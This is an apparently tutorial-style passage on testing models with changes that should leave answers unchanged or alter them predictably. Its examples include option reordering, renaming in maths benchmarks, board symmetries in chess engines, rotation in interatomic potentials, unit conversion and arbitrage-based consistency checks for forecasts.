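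The number of options matters too, but order can matter less with a long list of easy options than with a short list of hard ones. The OpenAI Decisions API had a pairwise flip rate of 13.5% when choosing among 151 kinds of assistant request, compared with 37.9% on MMLU-Pro, which has at most ten options per question. The number of steps matters in a different way, because it multiplies any instability the individual decisions already have.

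The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering reduces order effects. Decision models, which can't reason in text, show some of the largest effects, but they also differ from reasoning models in training and size. Experiments that change only the amount of reasoning are more informative. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised Gemini-Pro's reasoning allowance from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens on hard medical questions, the flip rate from reordering the evidence passages fell from 41% to 28%. On MMLU-Pro, where they reordered the options, the flip rate stayed between 8% and 12% for both Gemini models, regardless of how much the models reasoned.

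Reasoning helps small models even less reliably. Hanna and Feng found that telling Llama-3.1-8B to reason first barely changed its flip rate. The two small models in the LSAT study learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, but shuffling the options still changed at least a quarter of their answers. Reasoning seems to help when it leads the model to a clear answer, but if the model is still unsure after thinking for a long time, the options remain as closely matched as before.

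## Renaming people, products and variables

Renaming works on almost any text that mentions a person, a product or a variable, including questions with open answers, whereas reordering requires a list of options. Renaming can also expose memorisation. A model that saw a benchmark problem in training may recall the answer from the published wording, and new names change that wording but not the solution.

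### Building the check

The tester turns a problem into a *template* by replacing each name with a slot:

> {P} picks 24 {fruit}. {P} gives a third of them to {Q} and packs the rest into bags of 4. How many bags does {P} fill?

| | P | Q | Fruit | Solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First renaming | Maria | Tom | plums | 24 − 8 = 16, and 16 ÷ 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Second renaming | Oluwaseun | Ingrid | rambutans | 24 − 8 = 16, and 16 ÷ 4 = 4 | 4 |

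If there are *a* pieces of fruit and each bag holds *b*, the answer is 2*a*/(3*b*). The formula contains no names, so renaming doesn't change the answer, and the tester can compare the two replies without knowing that the answer is 4. Changing the 24 to 36 does change the answer, to 6, so the tester needs the formula to grade the reply.

The tester has to replace the old names everywhere, change pronouns and possessives to match, and avoid giving two things the same name. Renaming r to h in πr²h, for example, would turn it into πh³. As with any irrelevant change, they also have to check that the old name wasn't evidence for the answer.

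### Names and numbers in school arithmetic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models and also changed only the names or only the numbers. With new names, accuracy varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, but the score on the original problems was close to the middle of that range. New numbers lowered accuracy more and made it vary more. Changing both had the largest effect:

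| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% |

The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied that most of the drops were too small to support this. On 100 problems, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so differences of several points between sets of problems are normal. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The evidence of a decline across all the models together was weak.

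The new numbers were also larger. One original problem had 62 toys, but its template allowed only 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that arithmetic errors caused by the larger numbers in this template would alone lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points. Its measured drop on the whole benchmark was 5.9 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that allowed for some templates being harder than others. The results changed significantly for eight models. For four of them, the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

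Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to the critics that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so every answer that was originally right should stay right. Some of Gemma2-9b's correct answers became wrong even when only the names changed. This is a good reply because the researchers made the open models always choose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. It shows that some answers depended on names, but not that the model had memorised the problems or that accuracy fell substantially across all models.

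The drop on these problems has mostly disappeared for strong models, and GPT-4o barely had one in 2024. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on 1,000 problems with new names and numbers. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tested several languages, new names lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's score by 1.8 points on average and DeepSeek V3's by 4.7, although this setting apparently also added irrelevant context. Every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points when problems had both new numbers and irrelevant context.

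The most dramatic result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding clauses, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. With these clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found nearly the same drop with 945 newly written clauses, but GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them as truly irrelevant. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero. Because the drop disappeared even for GPT-4o, the older model, ambiguous clauses were the likely cause.

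### Renamed variables in Putnam problems

The Putnam competition sets university students much harder problems. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) altered 100 of them. They changed only the variables in 63 and both the variables and the constants in the other 37. o1-preview's score fell from 51% to 43% and GPT-4o's from 30% to 22%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 28% to 27%. The researchers also reworded the problems, so renaming may not explain the whole drop.

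In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) isolated the effect of names by renaming the variables in 1,051 Putnam problems in four ways and changing nothing else. The table shows the new names for V, r and h in one formula, and the results for 18 models and for a newer one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they tested on a sample of 100 problems.

| New names | Example | Average change, 18 models | Solved originals missed after renaming | Change, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
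|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume, radius, altitude | −0.8 points | 30.0% | −3.5 points |
| Unrelated words | calendar, monument, daybreak | −2.7 | 33.6% | −4.7 |
| Misleading | surfacearea, perimeterlength, depthvalue | −2.9 | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Random letters | mnbvcxza, qzxwvtnp, yrklsfhd | −3.2 | 35.7% | −11.8 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the drop with random letters was statistically significant. Even so, these results give no sign that newer models have overcome the problem.

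Most of the losses in the fourth column are probably noise. The 18 models solved 28.3% of the original problems on average. Losing 30% of those would by itself lower accuracy by 8.5 points, but accuracy with descriptive names fell by only 0.8 points, so the models must have newly solved almost as many problems as they lost. Hao and colleagues asked each question only once in their main study, so they couldn't separate the effect of a new name from that of a second attempt. Descriptive names should be harmless, so the losses with them give a rough estimate of the noise. With random letters, the share of lost problems was less than six points higher.

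The researchers also rewrote each problem to change the setting and the answer but keep the plan of the proof. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, much more than with new names. It fell by only 3.4 points on the 537 pairs that a language model judged equally difficult, so part of the larger drop probably came from some rewritten problems being harder.

### Variable names in code

Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, whereas swapping the names of two built-in functions changes the right answer. But a name like total_price suggests what the variable holds. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that renaming can change a model's conclusions about code that behaves exactly as before. It describes names as useful signals that may be wrong. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports in its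 overview of earlier work that misleading names often do more harm than random ones when models search for code or look for duplicates.

*ALIAS* (2026) shows how the grader can cause a drop in scores after renaming. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. In 64 of the tasks, one grader required a name that the task description didn't reveal. Success under that grader fell from 12.5% to zero after renaming. Under a second grader, which checked only how the specification behaved, success fell from 22.8% to 20.3%, which could be chance. With the original names, the model could sometimes guess or remember the name the first grader required. After renaming it couldn't, but it wrote working specifications about as often as before.

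### Drugs and fictional characters

Sertraline and Zoloft are the generic and brand names of the same antidepressant, so swapping them shouldn't change the answer to a question about side effects. Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made such swaps in medical benchmarks and stated their result in the title, *Language models are surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks*. It's unclear whether 2026 models still have this weakness.

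A drop after such a swap can have several causes. The model may not know that the two names belong to the same drug, which the tester can check by asking it directly. The swap may also remove a clue, because many generic names have an ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-olol" in propranolol, and brand names usually don't. *What's in a Name?* (2026) calls the use of such word parts a morphological shortcut.

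Brand names are also a clue to who is speaking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), models' replies that recommended or mentioned sertraline used the name Zoloft 16.5% of the time when a clinician had asked and 35.3% of the time when patients asked for themselves. This finding is about the models' own wording, but a model that has learned this association might also interpret a question differently when it contains a brand name.

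Renaming characters can still lower current models' scores on questions about fiction. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models can recognise hostility behind polite words. The researchers renamed the characters in 508 questions, using two sets of pseudonyms, but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue. They had already excluded 17 questions that depended on a name or that they couldn't resolve. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Qwen3.8 models and a smaller base model lost 3.5 to 9.7 points. The original names may have helped the models recall the characters from training.

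### Finding the cause of a failure

A changed answer after renaming fits several explanations, and each needs its own control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat the original wording equally often | The answer changes just as often |
| Memorised problem | Rename fresh problems of equal difficulty too | Renaming hurts only the old problems |
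| Unfamiliar or awkward names | The same fresh problems | Renaming hurts old and fresh problems alike |
| Word association | Let two names trade places in the same problem | The model favours one name in either role |
| Informative name | Ask people to solve both versions | People's answers change too |

Noise can look like an effect in a small sample. When *INDUCTION* (2026) renamed the symbols in 30 logic problems, Gemini 3 solved two fewer problems (its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3%) and GPT-5.2 solved two more (66.7% to 73.3%).

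To test for memorisation, the tester needs four accuracies, for old and fresh problems with and without new names. The part of the drop that is specific to old problems is

(old − old renamed) − (fresh − fresh renamed).

If renaming lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% on old problems and from 72% to 69% on fresh ones, 7 of the 10 points are specific to the old problems. This comparison only works if the fresh problems are as hard as the old ones and appeared after the model was trained. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention GSM1K, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and complexity, as a test for this kind of overfitting.

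Gulati and colleagues deliberately induced memorisation by training a model on Putnam problems until its accuracy on the originals rose from 23% to 80%. On the altered versions it rose only from 12% to 33%, so the gap grew from 11 to 47 points. In 63 of the 100 altered problems, the original answer was still correct, but the model must have got at least 30 of those wrong. It had learned answers that it couldn't retrieve from the new wording. The rise to 33% suggests that training on the original problems can also improve performance on renamed ones, so a small drop in accuracy after renaming doesn't rule out contamination.

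### There is no complete set of names

The result depends on which names the tester chooses, because there is no complete or balanced set of names to test, as there is for the orders of a list of options.

The flip rate is especially hard to interpret because it depends on how many names are tested. If each new name has an independent 1% chance of changing the answer, five names will expose a change on 4.9% of questions and 50 names on 39.5%. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) counts a problem as solved only if the model gets the original and every new version right. Like worst-case accuracy and unlike average accuracy, this measure can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds versions.

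Even an average needs a margin of error that covers the names as well as the questions. If a tester uses the same M names in all N questions, the variance of the average accuracy is roughly

σ²(questions)/N + σ²(names)/M + σ²(remainder)/(NM).

Adding questions does not change the middle term. If accuracy varies between names with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with four names has a standard error of at least 1 point, however many questions it includes. Drawing new names for each question avoids this, because the differences between names then average out over the questions. Długosz and colleagues point out that psychologists have warned since 1973 against treating a sample of words as if it represented the whole language.

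A tester can still cancel out a model's general preference for one of two names by swapping them. *You are grounded!* (2020) did this with 26 templates, each with two name slots. The correct name changes with the swap, so the tester has to compare which role the model chose. Models trained on one reading benchmark, SQuAD, often chose a different role after the swap, while those trained on another, Winogrande, mostly did not. Swapping two names doesn't show how a model treats other names, so a result for common English first names may not hold for Yoruba names or the names of drugs.

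## Symmetries of chess boards, images and molecules

There are exactly eight ways to turn or flip a square board so that it covers the same squares again. Unlike possible names, these can all be listed. The table shows where a knight on b1 ends up after each one.

| Change | New square |
|---|---|
| Leave the board alone | b1 |
| Quarter turn clockwise | a7 |
| Half turn | g8 |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | h2 |
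| Flip left to right | g1 |
| Flip top to bottom | b8 |
| Flip over the diagonal from a1 to h8 | a2 |
| Flip over the diagonal from a8 to h1 | h7 |

These eight changes form a *symmetry group* because doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the eight, and each can be undone by one of the eight. The 24 reorderings of four options also form a group, as do the four cyclic reorderings.

### Why a turned board keeps its value

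The value of a chess position is the result if both sides play perfectly. Nobody knows it for most positions. But if the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, we can prove that all eight versions have the same value:

1. Kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move by the same rules in every direction, so each legal move has exactly one counterpart on the turned or flipped board.
2. Checkmates and stalemates therefore have counterparts too, and every possible game has a twin with the same result.
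3. Working backwards from the final positions, the best result that a player can force is the same on both boards.

The proof fails when there are pawns, which only move towards one end of the board, or when a player can still castle, which requires the king and rook to be on particular squares. A left-to-right flip keeps the pawns' direction, so it is valid with pawns as long as nobody can castle. A *colour swap* flips the board top to bottom and exchanges the colours of the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights. It is valid for any position.

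### A superhuman player that contradicts itself

Fluri and colleagues applied these checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They let it search 400 nodes (look-ahead steps) per position.

For the rotations and flips, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in real games. The other three checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Besides the colour swap, they compared the ratings before and after a forced move, where the player has only one legal move, and before and after the move that Leela itself recommended. The table shows how often two ratings that should match differed by more than a given amount:

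| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If q is the rating and d the probability of a draw, the probability of winning is (q + 1 − d)/2. A rating difference of 0.5 therefore changes the probability of winning by 25 percentage points if the probability of a draw stays the same. About 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions had a difference that large.

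The rows aren't directly comparable. For rotations and flips, the researchers recorded the largest difference across seven changed boards, which gives each position more chances to fail. The recommended-move check is also not quite exact, because a rating can legitimately shift a little as the game nears its end.

A superhuman player can fail a test that a beginner could mark because playing strength is an average over many decisions. A misjudged position doesn't affect the engine's results if it never comes up or if the engine picks a good move anyway. But some of the failures were in positions from real games. In one, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate was 0%, because the move had given White a chance to checkmate.

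More search makes Leela's ratings more consistent, but slowly. In the recommended-move check, 32.9% of ratings differed by more than 0.1 when Leela didn't look ahead, 2.6% did at 400 nodes, and 0.5% did at 3,200 nodes.

As failures become rarer, random sampling becomes a poor way to find them. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which treats positions like a breeding population. It started with 1,000 random positions and selected those whose rating changed most after a half turn. It then swapped pieces between pairs of them, made small random changes, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. Each search covered 50,000 positions, with Leela at 1,600 nodes:

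| Search | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic, three runs | 3.7–3.8% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic search found about as many small failures as random sampling but many more large ones. These percentages don't estimate how often Leela fails in ordinary use, because the algorithm searches for positions where it fails. Positions bred from the same ancestors may also expose the same weakness, so there could be fewer separate faults than failures.

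### Are these failures faults?

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed all four checks. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) independently found similar deviations when they tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated that study and got the same results under the original conditions. About one colour-swapped position in ten failed even the loosest criterion, which allows differences of up to one pawn. However, the original study had let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead, and many of its positions were random or artificial. Looking 20 half-moves ahead didn't help on those positions, but on 21,000 positions from real games, differences of more than 0.3 pawns almost disappeared at that depth.

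The researchers also found the main cause, which is again order. Stockfish considers the legal moves in sequence and skips lines that already look worse than the best one so far. Flipping the board changes the order of the moves, and so changes which lines it skips. When the researchers forced the order to match on both boards, 95% of the differences on random positions disappeared at a depth of ten. At a depth of 20, only 10% disappeared completely, though about half shrank to less than 0.4 pawns.

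Martin and colleagues call this a feature, not a bug, because a fix would slow the engine down without making it play better. That is fair, since the program does what its developers intended, but two different ratings of equivalent positions still can't both be exactly right. The check has found an estimation error, whereas the swapped equations in Chen and colleagues' early example exposed a programming mistake.

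Language models do far worse. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation*, asked six models to rate 500 pawnless positions, given in standard chess notation, before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering. No model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the positions. When the board was flipped left to right instead, the best model's ratings were that close for 76.0% of them.

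The models often misread the turned board. They refused to rate 1,367 turned positions, and in 818 of these the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. So the half-turn test mostly measured whether the models could read the notation, not how well they judged the position. The refusals also distort the averages. GPT-5.1 had the largest average difference, but it gave ordinary ratings to both boards in 366 pairs, compared with 32 for DeepSeek Chat.

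### Which flips keep the class of an image

A square image has the same eight symmetries as a chessboard, but no rules of a game settle whether they preserve the right answer. That depends on what the picture shows and what the classes are:

| Picture | After a left-to-right flip | After a half turn |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | cat |
| Cells under a microscope | same cells | same cells |
| Handwritten 6 | not a digit | 9 |
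| Letter b | d | q |
| Road sign with an arrow to the left | arrow to the right | arrow to the right |

A valid change can still produce an unusual image. A model trained on ordinary photographs has seen few upside-down cats, so failing on one is weak evidence of how it handles upright cats. Some rotations also alter the picture slightly. A quarter turn only moves the pixels, but for a ten-degree turn the software must blend neighbouring pixels and fill in the corners.

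A change can also be valid without being very useful. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, Zhu, An and Huang (2021) estimated the smallest number of images from which a whole dataset could be approximately recovered by applying a given change. Models tended to gain more from invariance to a change when that number was small. The most useful change was a different viewing angle for a dataset of three-dimensional objects, and cropping for the other three datasets. The consistency of an image model's answers under such changes can also help predict its accuracy.

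### Energies stay the same and forces turn

Chemists use *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, to simulate materials and molecules. Empty space has no preferred direction, so turning a whole molecule can't change its energy. If x is the list of atomic positions and R a rotation, then

E(Rx) = E(x).

The forces behave differently. If a force pulls a hydrogen atom to the east and we turn the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the force has to pull it to the north. This follows from the first equation, because the force is the negative slope of the energy, F(x) = −∇E(x). Taking the slope of both sides with respect to x gives

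RᵀF(Rx) = F(x), and therefore F(Rx) = R F(x).

The energy is invariant and the forces are equivariant. There are infinitely many rotations, so a test can only sample them.

Developers can build the symmetry into a model, so that it holds exactly apart from rounding errors. They can also leave it out and train the model on randomly rotated copies of its examples, which is called *augmentation*. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, tested the second approach by training a model called PET on 1,593 arrangements of liquid water, rotated at random, and then running simulations with it.

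The first test used a single water molecule in a vacuum, a situation absent from the training data. With nothing around it, the molecule should keep spinning about the same axis, but the model's errors produced a small twisting force that made the axis slowly drift. The molecule also slightly preferred some orientations over others.

For liquid water, the model and a version that averaged its predictions over 36 orientations produced the same structure and the same speeds of molecular movement and rotation, within statistical error. For ice, the forces in the two versions differed by less than 0.1% of their typical size.

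These results cover one model and one substance. Langer and colleagues caution that no amount of testing can rule out rare cases with absurd predictions.

### Should developers build the symmetry in?

Two years later, the same research group scaled PET up to 730 million parameters and a wide range of materials. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many altered copies of an example a model would need to learn each symmetry:

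| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift within a small repeating cell | about 1,000,000 |
| Swapping identical atoms, 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

This explains why almost every modern potential has the last two built in, while researchers still debate whether to build in rotation. Large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so a model doesn't need all 20,000 copies of each one. On a benchmark for discovering stable materials, PET scored 0.924, compared with 0.925 for the best model with built-in rotational symmetry. On a set of small molecules, its energy errors were lower than three competitors' in all seven categories. It needed more passes through the training data, but once trained it combined accuracy and speed well.

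There are good arguments against relying on augmentation. Learning a symmetry exactly takes many randomly transformed copies, because the remaining violation shrinks only with the square root of their number, as *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes. Making the violation ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many copies. Augmentation may also be an inefficient way to learn. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), a model trained with an extra objective that rewarded equivariance had less than half the force error of one trained with augmentation alone (255 against 600 meV/Å). With more data, the gap in energy errors closed, but the model with the extra objective still predicted forces better.

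*The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) makes a stronger claim for built-in symmetry. Error typically falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of training examples. Most improvements leave α unchanged, but equivariance increases it, so its advantage grows with more data. If α rose from 0.25 to 0.5, halving the error would take 4 times as much data instead of 16. However, the claim is based on a comparison with a model that was already invariant under rotation. That comparison supports carrying the symmetry through a network's internal layers, but doesn't test models that learn it from data.

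*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, mentions recent work suggesting that exact symmetry may limit models' performance as data grows, and calls for more systematic comparisons. PET's results show that models don't need built-in rotational symmetry for top accuracy, but it would take such comparisons to show whether leaving it out is better.

### How large a violation matters

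A pass-or-fail check would reject PET outright. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 potentials against exact physical laws, without any reference energies. Their score is

S = exp(−d/λ),

where d is the size of the violation and λ a fixed tolerance. On rotation, models with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while the PET models scored 0.000. But every violation larger than about 7.6λ rounds to 0.000, so the score can't distinguish a modest violation from a disastrous one.

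It is more informative to compare the violation with the model's total error. Suppose we turn a molecule through all orientations. The true energy y stays fixed, while the model's prediction varies around an average f̄ with variance v. The mean squared error over all orientations is then

(f̄ − y)² + v.

The violation v is part of the error, so it can't exceed the error, and a very accurate model can break the symmetry only slightly. If the typical error is 3 units and the typical variation between orientations is 1, averaging over orientations reduces the error only to √(3² − 1²), or about 2.8. This is a likely reason averaging over rotations made little difference to most of PET's benchmark scores.

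The violation also has to be small compared with the difference the user wants to measure. In the ice test, the competing structures differed in energy by only 0.3 meV per molecule, but the missing symmetry caused an error of about 0.02 meV, which was too small to affect the comparison.

Sometimes a tiny violation of symmetry decides the outcome. In one crystal structure of titanium, the forces cancel exactly, but any nudge makes the crystal collapse into a more stable form. A model with exact symmetry provides no nudge, so the crystal stays as it is. With PET, Bigi and colleagues found that the small leftover asymmetry was enough to cause the collapse, and averaging over orientations only delayed it. The result isn't absurd, since the new structure is more stable, but it would mislead someone who wanted to study the original one. The researchers could prevent the collapse by removing the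 part of the forces that broke the crystal's symmetry.

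## Changes that should alter the answer in a known way

When a molecule turns, the forces on its atoms have to turn with it, so a model that predicted the same forces as before would be wrong. A test of this property involves two changes: T, which the tester makes to the question, and T′, which the answer should undergo as a result. A model f is *equivariant* if

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

for every question x. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the answer alone.

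Reordering the options can test either property, depending on whether the tester compares the content of the answers or their letters. In the radiator question, suppose T moves the last option to the top and the others down one place. The correct answer is still "heat", so T′ leaves the content unchanged. But heat moves from A to B, so for letters T′ turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A.

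### What an invariance test can't catch

A model whose answers don't depend on the question passes every invariance test. Suppose the radiator question is about an electric radiator. The tester makes one version with the reordering just described and a separate version that replaces "gives off" with "takes in", which changes the correct answer to electrical.

| Model | Original | Reordered | "Takes in" | Same content after reordering? | New content after the edit? |
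|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "light" | light | light | light | yes | no |
| Always answers A | heat | electrical | heat | no | no |
| Answers correctly | heat | heat | electrical | yes | yes |
| Confuses giving off and taking in | electrical | electrical | heat | yes | yes |

The edit exposes the model that always answers "light", which reordering the options could never expose. The model in the last row passes both tests but is wrong every time. It would also pass a stricter test that required heat and electrical to swap.

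A model that always gives the same answer can also pass an equivariance test if T′ leaves that answer unchanged. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They then reversed the scale, so each new rating should have been 6 minus the old one. A model that rated every sentence 3 would have passed, because 6 − 3 = 3. The ten models broke the rule on between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of ratings. With random sampling turned on, reversing the scale still changed significantly more ratings than repetition did for six of the ten models.

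### Converting units

To convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 1.8 and add 32, so an answer of 20 °C has to become 68 °F. A difference between two temperatures follows another rule, because the 32 cancels out:

(1.8a + 32) − (1.8b + 32) = 1.8(a − b).

If Tuesday was 20 °C warmer than Monday, it was 36 °F warmer. A tester who expected 68 °F, which is the conversion for a temperature of 20 °C, would count every correct reply as a failure. So the tester has to know what the number measures as well as its unit.

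The test also has to allow for rounding. If the true temperature is 20.4 °C, or 68.72 °F, a model that rounds correctly will answer 20 °C and 69 °F, although 20 °C converts to 68 °F. Rounding to whole degrees can shift the Celsius answer by up to 0.5 °C (0.9 °F) and the Fahrenheit answer by up to 0.5 °F, so the tolerance has to be 1.4 °F. Asking for one decimal place reduces it to 0.14 °F, so the test can detect smaller errors.

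*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models by asking for the same facts in different units, converting the replies back and comparing them with the true figures. A model's score was 100 minus its average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but only 29 on prices per pound. A perfectly equivariant model would have scored the same on both. If a model repeated its kilogram price when asked about a pound, the converted answer would be 2.2 times its original answer, so even a correct kilogram price would lead to a 100% error.

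The same model lost only 4 points when it had to give distances in miles instead of kilometres. Reasoning step by step removed most of the gaps for the largest models, which could recall a figure in its usual unit and then convert it. But the longer replies cost more. Getting a country's income per person in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to 300% more than getting it in US dollars.

The tester can also change the unit in the question but keep the unit of the answer, which makes the check an invariance test. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) reports this test on five open systems. Four lost at most 2.6 points of accuracy, but Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. It had multiplied correctly but hadn't converted the result from centimetres to metres.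 Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Most of these errors came from two of the four types of question, so the overall figure doesn't predict how the model would do on other questions.

Tests that change units need a more careful grader than tests that reorder options, because the reply is a number rather than a choice from a list. In another part of the experiment, Atta-Duncan wrote some quantities in scientific notation. The automatic grader accepted answers like 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, and accuracy appeared to fall to between 0.5% and 34.7%. Once the grader accepted both forms, accuracy was between 88.6% and 99.6%. The question must also state which unit the answer should be in. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which put unit changes into partly finished solutions, warns that many of its questions didn't state the unit.

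Models may make unit errors because they don't fully convert the quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart but dropped sharply when they were close. For close lengths, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred one length to the other. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. When the researchers altered the model's internal signals for these cues, its answers shifted accordingly.

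This suggests testing models with questions whose cues conflict. When comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, for example, the larger number has the smaller unit. Rewriting 1.2 m as 120 cm removes the conflict without changing the correct answer, so a model that relies on the cues is likely to change its reply.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

Nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known, but some errors can be detected immediately. If a model gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, it should give a 70% chance of no rain. Here T negates the question and T′ turns p into 1 − p. Developers can also use this relation to train models without labels.

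Changing a deadline gives a weaker relation. If people land on Mars by 2030, they will also have landed by 2035, so the probability for 2035 can't be lower. It can be higher by any amount, so no T′ gives the new answer exactly. A relation like this, in which the answer can move in only one direction, is called *monotonicity*. The relation holds for a first landing *by* 2035 but not for a first landing *in* 2035.

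Another relation connects a category with its parts. The probability that a customer's message is about travel should equal the sum of the probabilities of all the specific travel requests. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* asked models for both probabilities on three datasets and measured the disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The average disagreement was 0.22 to 0.35 for the decision model Jev and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya.

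A violation doesn't show which set of probabilities is better. The study also calculated the probability of each specific request by multiplying the probability of its category by the request's probability within that category. On the digital-assistant requests of CLINC150, this lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 points but raised Laya's by 21.3.

### Turning inconsistent forecasts into a number

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, and is willing to bet at those odds. A trader could sell the forecaster one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader collects $1.10, pays $1 and keeps 10 cents either way. A guaranteed profit like this is called *arbitrage*.

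Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the largest profit that a trader can guarantee as a measure of inconsistency. They replace the tickets with a logarithmic rule. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p gains log(p/a) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't, where a negative gain is a loss. For an event with forecast a and a negation with forecast b, the calculation goes like this:

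1. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent.
2. If the event happens, the total profit is log(p/a) + log(p/(1 − b)).
3. If it doesn't, the total profit is log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − p)/b).
4. Raising p increases the profit in step 2 and reduces the one in step 3. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest when they are equal.

Solving for p and substituting it back gives

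V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

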